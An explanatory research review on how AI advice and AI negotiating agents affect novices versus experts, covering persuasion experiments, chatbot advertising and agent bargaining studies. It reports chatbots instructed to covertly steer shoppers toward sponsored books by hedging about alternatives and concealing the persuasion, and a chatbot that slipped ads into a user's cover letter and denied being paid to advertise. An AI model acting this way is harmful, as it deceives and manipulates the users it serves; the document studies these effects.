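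Whether AI advice narrows or widens the gap overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. For the most and least experienced radiologists, the average gap in accuracy would be

gap = 2.6 + 23.1 × e

where e is the share of suggestions that are wrong and the gap is in percentage points. At an error rate of 5% the gap is about 4 points, and at the experiment's 30% it is about 10. Suppose the two groups would be 8 points apart if they worked without AI. The AI would then narrow the gap as long as fewer than about 23% of its suggestions were wrong.

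This assumes that people trust the AI equally whatever its error rate, which is unlikely if they get feedback. It also assumes that errors are accidental, but a seller has a reason to make its persuasive AI wrong where errors are profitable and customers are unlikely to notice. The AI's overall error rate could be low while its advice on the most expensive decision is badly slanted.

### A prior answer, a way to check, and feedback

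Experts often have an answer in mind before they ask for advice, so they can compare the two. A novice who asks a chatbot which boiler to buy may have no view at all. In that case the chatbot doesn't have to change her mind, and its answer can't make her suspicious by contradicting her own.

Experts who form their own answer before seeing the AI's can also be falsely reassured if the AI makes the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* describes research on pathologists who had misjudged how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI's estimate matched theirs, it reinforced the mistake. An expert who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation may stop checking too early.

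Experts are also better placed to check a claim, since they know which reference book or colleague to consult. A novice can also look things up, but she has to suspect a problem first. The experiments mostly excluded the experts' advantage, because Jones and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Chanda and colleagues all told participants not to use outside sources. The Pakistani trial did allow conventional resources, and flawed advice still did damage, perhaps because the doctors had only 75 minutes for six cases.

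Feedback may be the expert's most important advantage, because it teaches people which advisers to trust even when they can't judge the arguments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback resisted some false claims in the early conversations, when they felt sure of their own answers. But in the fifth conversation, they trusted the chatbot as much as participants did whose chatbot had been right throughout. They apparently needed someone to confirm that the chatbot had been wrong.

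In many markets, nobody finds out whether the advice or service they received was good. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial, dietary and career advice may arrive long after the conversation, and that a failed job application or business decision can have many causes besides bad advice. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer. Economists call products and services "credence goods" if buyers can't judge their quality even after using them, as with many repairs. If a garage replaces a working water pump, the car runs afterwards and the owner has no reason to complain.

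Investments show how slow feedback can be even when results are published every year. Suppose a chatbot steers savers into a fund that earns 1 percentage point a year less than a similar one on average, and the difference between the two funds typically varies by 5 points from year to year. The number of years a saver must wait before the average difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, is

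years = (2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100

The saver will never find out from her own returns. A pension consultant who follows 25 such pairs of funds could find out in about four years, if the pairs' results vary independently. Her advantage comes from seeing many more outcomes, so she doesn't need to understand any single fund better than the saver does. A doctor who reads thousands of mammograms has the same advantage only if she learns which patients turned out to have cancer.

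## Shoppers steered by a chatbot that sells

Choosing a novel has no right answer, so the book a shopper picks can't show whether a chatbot misled her. In their eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues addressed this by choosing the promoted books at random. One book in five was sponsored, so shoppers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade shoppers, 61.2% of them picked a sponsored book.

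The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer regular readers without most of them noticing. It doesn't compare readers who know a lot with readers who know little. A few other consumer studies measured some kind of knowledge, but none found that it clearly protected people from an AI seller.

### Five ways to promote a book

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, priced between about $3 and $10. They expected to receive the book they chose. About a fifth used an ordinary search page, and the rest told a chatbot what they wanted. The chatbot ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time it searched the catalogue, the software returned the five closest matches, with one marked at random as sponsored.

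The researchers tested five kinds of promotion:

- search placement, which put sponsored books at the top of the results without a label
- chat placement, in which the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally
- persuasion, in which the chatbot had instructions to get people to choose sponsored books
- labelled persuasion, which added a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books
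- hidden persuasion, in which the chatbot also had instructions to conceal what it was doing

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

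Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade mattered more, and it had an effect with every model. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

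The label and warning together cut sponsored choices by 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they may have helped a fair amount or not at all. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others, because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February. Even if the fall were as large as 15.2 points, close to half of shoppers would still have chosen a sponsored book.

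Some of the shoppers who reported bias were probably suspicious by nature. In the search condition, 11.7% of shoppers reported bias, but they were barely better than chance at naming the sponsored books. The 22.3% who suspected the persuasive chatbot were much more accurate, with 80% of the books they named being sponsored. Most shoppers missed the bias because the possibility never occurred to them. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, since knowing about books does not prompt shoppers to think about the motive behind a recommendation.

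Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's effect by about 20 points and roughly halved detection accuracy. A shop worried about complaints might well accept the smaller effect to make the persuasion harder to detect.

### Running down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots steered shoppers. They listed 11 tactics and had three AI models check every book description for each one, counting a tactic only if all three agreed it was there.

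In the ordinary persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Claims that a book suited the individual reader were 65 points more common. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the other books, as were flat, minimal descriptions, by 42 points. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Plainly false praise, such as an inflated rating, was rare.

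An invented example shows how these tactics work together. A reader asks a chatbot for a slow mystery set in a small town and mentions a novel she loved last year about a village schoolteacher. The search returns five small-town mysteries, and the software marks one as sponsored. The chatbot puts that book first. It calls the story unforgettable, explains over several sentences why someone who loved the schoolteacher would feel at home in it, and describes the harbour in winter. It calls the second book well written but slow in the middle. It describes the third only as "a detective story set in Maine", says the fourth is clever but may be too dark for what she wants, and gives the fifth a single line.

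Everything in that answer could be true. All five books fit the request, and many slow mysteries drag in the middle, perhaps including the sponsored one. The reader could catch the chatbot by noticing that it gave a drawback for every book but one. Otherwise she would need to know the other four well enough to realise that it had undersold them, and few people do, even among those who read a lot of crime novels.

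Tactics that made the alternatives look worse best predicted whether shoppers chose the sponsored book. Shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose it when the chatbot hedged about every alternative but never about the sponsored book than when it hedged equally about all the books. The corresponding difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for claims of personal fit.

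Praise had no detectable link with success, but it may still have helped. The chatbots praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, so there were hardly any conversations without praise to compare. The other figures are also only associations, because each chatbot chose its tactics as the conversation went along. A shopper who was already warming to the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to talk more about how well it suited her.

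The hidden persuasion condition offers some further support. In that condition, the chatbots toned down their caveats, almost stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, and persuaded fewer people. Differences in tactics statistically accounted for 57% of the drop in persuasion.

Buyers who have learned to distrust sales pitches usually discount the praise. But a shopper who discounts the chatbot's praise for the sponsored book and still believes its warnings about the other four is partly credulous, in the economists' sense, and may choose the sponsored book anyway.

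### What the shoppers lost

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. But 33.1% kept their book in the search condition, compared with 37.6% after persuasion, 38.7% after labelled persuasion and 38.2% after hidden persuasion, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

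However, the choice between a book and a dollar is a crude measure of harm. About two thirds of participants gave up a book for $1 when the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most people can't have cared much about the book they chose, whether or not they were persuaded to choose it. The measure also misses any loss that doesn't bring the book's value to the participant below $1. Someone who would have valued her own choice at $6 and values the sponsored one at $2 keeps the book either way. And participants had only a description to go on, which the chatbot itself supplied in the persuasion conditions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as the absence of a significant decline on one measure, and warns against equating the choice of a product with what the buyer gains from it.

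The researchers then told everybody the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. In the persuasion conditions, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up. The book had not changed, so these people had either reconsidered how good it was or resented the way they came to choose it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start.

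Random sponsorship limits what we can learn about harm from the experiment, because it makes the sponsored book as good as the others on average. Suppose the five books are worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 to any reader. An expert choosing alone picks the best one and gets $5 of value. A novice who can't tell them apart picks at random and averages $3. If a chatbot steers both to a random book, then on average the expert loses $2 and the novice loses nothing.

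A real sponsor might pay to promote the worst book, and if the chatbot succeeded, the expert would lose $4 and the novice $2. As with quiz answers, the expert has more to lose, so novices would lose more on average only if the chatbot persuaded them more than twice as often. An expert would be more likely to reject the worst book, but the experiment can't show how much more. The calculation also leaves out price, which novices are often worst at judging.

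Real advertisers could also match products to customers, which might make the steering both more effective and less harmful. Participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up online. People buying a boiler would have more reason to check what the chatbot told them, and an expert would know where to look.

There is some evidence that an AI's wording still matters when people think harder about a purchase. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people, one on a product people choose with little thought and one on a product they consider more carefully. When the explanation only mentioned that an option was sustainable, people chose it about as often as they would by chance. Stressing the good it would do, or that other people choose it, roughly doubled the odds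 that people would pick it, for both kinds of product. The experiments were meant to promote greener choices, but a seller could word its explanations the same way.

### Do better informed shoppers resist?

Salvi and colleagues found low persuasion knowledge among shoppers in general. Everyone in their experiment read eBooks regularly, so they had no real novices to compare with experts. They list AI literacy, the type of product and the financial stakes as possible moderators for future research.

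Dividing the participants by knowledge would have settled little anyway. If half of the shoppers in the persuasion condition knew a lot about AI and half knew little, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more between the halves. Pooling all three persuasion conditions would lower that threshold to about 8 points.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing moderators. In the study, 274 Americans either watched a video on the history of AI or played a short game in which they acted out the training of a language model, including how it learns to persuade. Each participant then met one of three persuaders. The first acted as a booking assistant and steered people towards "Featured" hotels from a list of five in New York. The second asked for donations to a charity, and the third tried to get money by any means.

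Across the three scenarios, the game cut the odds of giving in by 42%. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The result only just reached statistical significance, and no real money changed hands.

Prior knowledge did not clearly help people resist. Those who rated their AI expertise higher, or knew more about persuasion strategies, were somewhat less likely to give in, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. People who reported more experience of persuasion were more likely to give in, perhaps because those who often give in have more experiences to report. The game raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who gave in.

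These are also differences in how often people gave in to an AI, with no human persuader for comparison, so they can't show whether AI widens the gap between experts and novices. Fan and colleagues also didn't test whether knowing New York hotels, or their usual prices, made any difference.

Two other studies considered financial literacy, though neither involved an AI that was selling something. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), 1,201 people responded to descriptions of investments and took a five-question financial literacy test. Their test scores did not significantly change the effect of the experimental treatment. But 77.5% of participants scored at least four out of five, so few had low literacy. The study also measured whether people held back warnings about fraud, not what they bought.

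In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could change their allocation. Both recommendations were based on the same information, but GPT-4 Turbo's was riskier than GPT-4o's.

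About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. The riskier recommendation put 40 percentage points more of the money into high-risk products, and people who saw it ended up with 13.7 points more in them. They could expect higher returns, but not detectably higher relative to the risk. So neither group was clearly worse off, though a seller could still profit from this kind of effect. On a $100,000 pension, 13.7 points is $13,700, and if annual fees on the riskier products were 1 percentage point higher, the seller would collect another $137 a year.

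Participants who wrongly believed their original portfolio was better than the AI's changed it as much as other participants did, but fewer of their changes followed the advice. That fits rational updating, and it means resistance to advice is not a sign of expertise. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after people had decided, so some may have been justifying their choices.

Choi and colleagues adjusted their estimate for financial literacy, and it barely changed. Researchers use this kind of adjustment to check whether the groups happened to differ in literacy. To find out whether literate savers follow AI advice less, they would have to compare the effect on savers with high and low literacy scores.

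### Advertisements inside answers

A chatbot can also slip a product into an answer when nobody is shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot at the University of Michigan that identified the topic of each conversation, profiled the user, picked a relevant brand at random, and worked it into its replies. The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. In a session of about half an hour, including questionnaires, they used it for a few short tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

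In the groups shown advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. About half of those who were shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only four people clicked on it. People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than the same model without advertisements. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for sources.

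The chatbot sometimes put advertising into text it wrote in the user's voice. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and got a draft in which the applicant explained how she used Canva, a design tool, in her teaching. Another participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

A few participants recognised the advertising at once, and one explained that most language models don't behave that way. This knowledge of the persuader probably helps more here than knowing about meal plans. But nearly everyone in the study had used ChatGPT before, so familiarity with chatbots can't have been enough. The groups had only about 30 people each, the models are now old, and the researchers measured opinions of the chatbot rather than purchases. So the results are better evidence that people overlook such advertising than that it makes them spend more.

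### What chatbots carry now

The advertisements in ChatGPT are much less intrusive than those in either experiment. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests sponsored ads in ChatGPT for free US users*. They appear below the answer and can include the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements do not influence answers and are always labelled and visually separate from them.

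ChatGPT's advertisements depend on the subject of the conversation and, if the user allows it, on earlier chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that none appear next to sensitive topics such as health and politics. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carry advertising, and that the search company Perplexity has experimented with it.

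If OpenAI keeps its promise, its advertisements are most like the eBook experiment's chat placement, which had little effect, and they are more clearly separated from the answer. The 61.2% figure describes what could happen if a company let the advertiser's interest shape the answer itself. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI plans to test more conversational advertisements but gives no date.

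For now, whether someone sees advertisements in ChatGPT depends most clearly on how much they pay. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on the more expensive ones. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. An expert on the Free plan may therefore see advertisements that a novice on a more expensive plan does not.

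## Small suppliers and people represented by weaker AI agents

When a supermarket chain negotiates with a small supplier, the supplier is usually the novice. The chain sees thousands of contracts and knows what similar suppliers have accepted, while the supplier sees only its own. A family firm may be expert at making jam but not know how much the chain would pay before switching to another brand.

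Large companies now use AI to conduct some negotiations with suppliers, and in a few markets both sides may soon use it. In experiments, people whose AI agents ran on weaker models mostly got worse prices, and in one experiment they did not seem to notice. Much less is known about real suppliers, because the published results mostly measure how much the large buyer saved.

### How each side's limit affects the price

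A buyer's reservation price is the most it will pay, and a seller's is the least it will accept. The difference is the surplus, the total gain from making the deal. Suppose the jam maker would accept as little as $90 a crate and the chain would pay up to $110. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the price they agree on determines how they split the $20 surplus.

If each side knows the other's limit, they may well settle near $100. If only the chain knows the other side's limit, it can offer $91 and refuse to go higher, and the jam maker is still better off accepting. If only the jam maker knows, it can hold out for $109.

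The chain can benefit even from a rough idea of the limit. Suppose it makes one final offer, p, and knows only that the jam maker's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $110. The chance of acceptance is (p − 80) ÷ 30, and the chain gains 110 − p if the jam maker accepts. Its expected gain is therefore

(110 − p) × (p − 80) ÷ 30

The chain's expected gain is largest when it offers $95, which gives the jam maker $5 of the surplus. If records of similar suppliers narrow the range to between $88 and $92, the chain does best to offer $92, which the jam maker is certain to accept. The jam maker then gets only $2, a loss of $3 a crate, although the chain told it nothing false.

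Better information can also prevent deals from falling through. A supplier whose limit was $100 would refuse an offer of $95, and both sides would miss out on a profitable deal. If the chain knew that the limit was between $98 and $102, it would offer $102, and the supplier would gain $2 and the chain $8.

Persuasion can change the limits themselves. The jam maker's $90 limit depends partly on what it thinks other shops would pay, so a chatbot that convinces the jam maker that demand for jam is weak may get it to accept $85.

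Experience helped people bargain long before AI. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations. Experienced traders captured more of the surplus, and patient buyers paid lower prices.

### Walmart's chatbot and its successors

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022). Hiring more people to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost Walmart more than it gained. In January 2021, its Canadian business began testing a chatbot from Pactum, whose other early customers included the electrical distributor Wesco (Fortune, 2021).

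The chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers in the pilot, above Walmart's target of 20%. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. In interviews, 83% of suppliers said the system was easy to use.

A 1.5% saving for the buyer can take a large share of a small supplier's profit. If a supplier sells Walmart $200,000 of goods a year at a 5% profit margin, it earns $10,000, and a 1.5% discount takes $3,000 of that. If it is also paid 20 days later and borrows at 10% a year to cover the delay, it loses about another $1,100.

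The supplier may get something in return, such as a longer contract, and an article in Harvard Business Review argues that standard terms weren't ideal for suppliers either. But one of the article's co-authors led the project at Walmart. A supplier can also find a chatbot easy to use without getting a good price from it.

Other large buyers have since adopted similar systems. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used AI to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts. The shipping company Maersk got better prices as its system negotiated more rounds with a given supplier, though a person approves the final agreement. Walmart's AI agrees restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also lists Boeing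 and BP among companies that automate procurement negotiations.

These systems could give buyers the kind of information that cost the jam maker $3 a crate. Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* advertises thousands of simultaneous negotiations, a live view of which suppliers have agreed or declined, and a record of every offer and counteroffer. Pactum presents the record as a way to audit the system. A buyer could also use it to estimate what similar suppliers will accept, while each supplier sees only its own conversation.

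Many small suppliers that negotiate with a chatbot would otherwise get a standard contract rather than a human negotiator. In an interview about Pactum, Procurement Magazine (2026) asserts that companies lack the staff to negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers. A supplier that already has generous terms could lose when the chatbot renegotiates them, while one with poor terms could gain.

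There appears to be no independent data on how much suppliers have gained or lost from any of these systems, or on whether small suppliers do worse than large ones. The available figures come mainly from the buyers, the software companies and researchers who have worked with them.

### An experiment with real possessions

In Walmart's pilot, human suppliers dealt with a chatbot. If both sides use AI agents, the side with the less capable agent may do worse, creating an agent quality gap. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested for this gap in a market for its employees' belongings.

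In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey. The real one was one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods.

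| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 pp higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price across the four markets was about $20, so the price differences were around 12% or 13%. In the real market, people averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, a Haiku user would have lost about $14 on prices and also missed some deals. In one of the largest differences, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

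Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may overstate Opus's advantage, because they cover only items that sold, and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model is worth having. But the models' names played no part in the bargaining, and because Opus and Haiku were assigned at random, it is unlikely that better hagglers ended up with Opus.

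### Whether the losers noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Participants also ranked their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

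Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence because the sample was small. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. If 61% of people really prefer the results they get from Opus, an experiment this size would detect that preference only about one time in six.

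On the other hand, participants could see their results from all four markets. Someone who sells a bike through an agent in real life gets one price and never learns what a better agent would have got, so most people would have even less chance than the participants of noticing that their agent was weaker.

Asking an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one told his to open with very low bids. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less than other buyers.

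The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly cheap items with people they would see again at work. Firms trying to make money might use much harsher tactics. Anthropic also didn't run a market where employees haggled for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the gap between Opus and Haiku is larger than the gap between a skilled human haggler and a poor one.

### Houses, cars and electronics

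Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger purchases in an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller's agent had the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget it was not supposed to exceed.

To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models were the weak ones.

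| Weak model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Fall in sale price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

Sellers lost about 9.5% on average. Zhu and colleagues call this lost profit, but the percentages refer to the price, so the loss of profit would be larger. Suppose a product has a list price of $100 and costs the seller $80. Two strong agents would agree on about $94, which leaves a profit of $14. A price 9.5% lower is about $85, which leaves a profit of $5.

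The weaker agents also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Across all budgets, buyers using the smaller Qwen model exceeded their limit about 12% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so about 6% of the time. None of the more capable models did so more than 3% of the time. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the ordinary retail price. Others kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of turns.

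Agents with more to spend also bargained less. The average discount was nearly 9 points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. This could hurt an inexperienced user who enters her whole bank balance as the budget, when an expert would enter the going rate.

### Newer models

The models that Zhu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones make some of these mistakes much less often, but they still differ in bargaining ability. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business and bargained with simulated suppliers. Each model's score measured how much of the bargaining range it kept. Accepting a supplier's first quote scored 0.50, and paying no more than the supplier's cost would score 1. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811.

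If the supplier's cost were $60 and the top of the range $100, the first quote would be $80. A buyer using Kimi would pay about $76, and a buyer using Opus about $68. The choice of model affected the score about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style.

These suppliers followed behaviour templates, so they could not respond with a better agent of their own. Bergemann and colleagues addressed this by having five leading models play both buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations. The best model opened with extreme offers, then conceded gradually. It got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. The model that conceded most readily got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals.

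Agreeable agents didn't secure more deals in that tournament, though a small supplier might expect one to protect its relationship with an important customer. Weaker models did well only when the two sides' limits were far enough apart to leave room for mistakes, and suppliers with thin margins rarely have that much room.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, briefly told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Here too the model mattered, and it made more difference to negotiating outcomes than the instructions did.

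But the market's main weakness was that agents had too little information about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent choosing between two books picked the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A more capable negotiator doesn't help much when it has misjudged which book its owner prefers.

### When the stronger model does worse

It can be hard to tell which model is the stronger negotiator. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), larger models bargained better within Google's Gemini series, but there was no such pattern across all the models tested. Buyers also did worse against a monopoly whichever model they used, so a good agent doesn't make up for having no other seller to buy from.

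Liang and Xu studied the question in a setting similar to the jam maker's. A supplier and a retailer had up to ten rounds of offers to agree on how many units to trade and for how much money. Both knew that a unit cost $30 to make and sold in shops for $60. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40.

At first sight, the weaker of two OpenAI models seems to have been the better buyer. GPT-5-mini buyers kept 41.9% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 buyers kept 37.9%. But in those negotiations, each model was bargaining with a copy of itself, so the GPT-5-mini buyers also faced weaker sellers. The picture changes when the two models meet:

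| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |

Both buyers and sellers did better with GPT-5.2, whichever agent the other side had. Upgrading to it gained buyers 3 to 10 points and sellers 7 to 14. Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, although in Project Deal the two mattered about equally. If the seller's model also matters more in real supply contracts, a small supplier has more to gain from a better agent than its customer does.

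Capability was a much poorer guide when the agents came from different companies. Liang and Xu also tested the most capable model they had from each of three companies. The share of the surplus that the supplier kept was roughly:

| Supplier's agent | Against GPT-5.2 | Against Gemini 3 Pro | Against Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Max | 34% | 21% | 9% |

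Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the toughest buyer but by far the softest seller. A supplier that used it against a retailer with Gemini would keep 21% of the surplus, compared with 46% if it had used GPT-5.2 or Gemini. The supplier could easily make this mistake because all three are leading models and a general ranking wouldn't show the difference. The exact shares will change as companies release new models, so a supplier that has read these results might still choose badly.

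Weak models also accepted contracts that lost money, despite instructions not to. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the oldest models, 0.6% of those between mid-range models, and none of those between copies of the most capable ones. Most failures involved two older models that don't reason at length before answering. Usually, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. A simple automatic check of the sums would catch many of these contracts, but Liang and Xu left out such checks to see how the models behaved without them.

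### Patience and instructions

In Liang and Xu's study, the agents' ability to wait affected how they shared the surplus more than the choice of model did. The researchers told both agents how much each side lost by waiting. At a patience of 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later was worth 90 cents, and at 0.4 it was worth 40 cents. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, buyers kept about 67% of the surplus when only they were patient, and about 26% when only the seller was.

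A jam maker that needs cash to pay its staff this month can't wait as long for a deal as a supermarket that stocks other brands. The jam maker would be at a disadvantage even if both sides had the same agent and the same information.

However, an owner can instruct an agent to bargain more patiently than the owner would. When a seller's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models got better results if the researchers set it to 0.9 in the instructions. The other side's agent was also given 0.9 as the seller's true patience, so this was in effect a successful bluff. The bluff might fail against a real supermarket if it knew from the supplier's accounts that the supplier couldn't afford to wait.

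Two results suggest that the right instructions can help, even though asking for aggressive bargaining achieved little in Project Deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly. Liang and Xu also cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the results.

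The difference may be due to how detailed the instructions were. People in Project Deal expressed a general preference in a short interview, whereas entrants in a competition presumably worked out detailed strategies. Someone who doesn't know how to brief an agent could therefore do worse than an expert who uses the same model.

Imas and colleagues' result is also the most direct evidence here on whether agents increase inequality compared with human bargaining. Outcomes varied more when agents bargained than when people did, but the result doesn't show that people with less market knowledge lost out. Outcomes would also vary more if some novices happened to write very good prompts.

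### Losing money without being gullible

Someone with a weaker agent can lose money without being persuaded or misled. The owner of the folding bike got $38 for it instead of $65, and he took no part in the conversation. Neither a warning about persuasive chatbots nor a habit of careful thinking would have helped him, because his agent made all the decisions.

Whether novices lose more than experts therefore depends partly on who has the better agents. As a rough guide,

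average gap = d × (E − N)

where d is the benefit of a better agent per deal, E is the share of experts who have one and N is the share of novices who do. In Project Deal, the better agent saved buyers $2.45 per purchase. If 80% of experts and 40% of novices had it, experts would pay about 98 cents less per purchase on average. If novices were as likely to have it as experts, this source of inequality would disappear, although individuals with weak agents would still lose. None of these experiments measured who would choose or pay for the better model.

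Market knowledge still matters when an agent negotiates, because the owner usually sets the limits. If the jam maker doesn't know that another shop would pay $90 and tells its agent to accept anything above $80, the agent may sell for $85 and report a success. A very skilled agent might get more than $90 anyway, but a mediocre one has no reason to hold out for that much.

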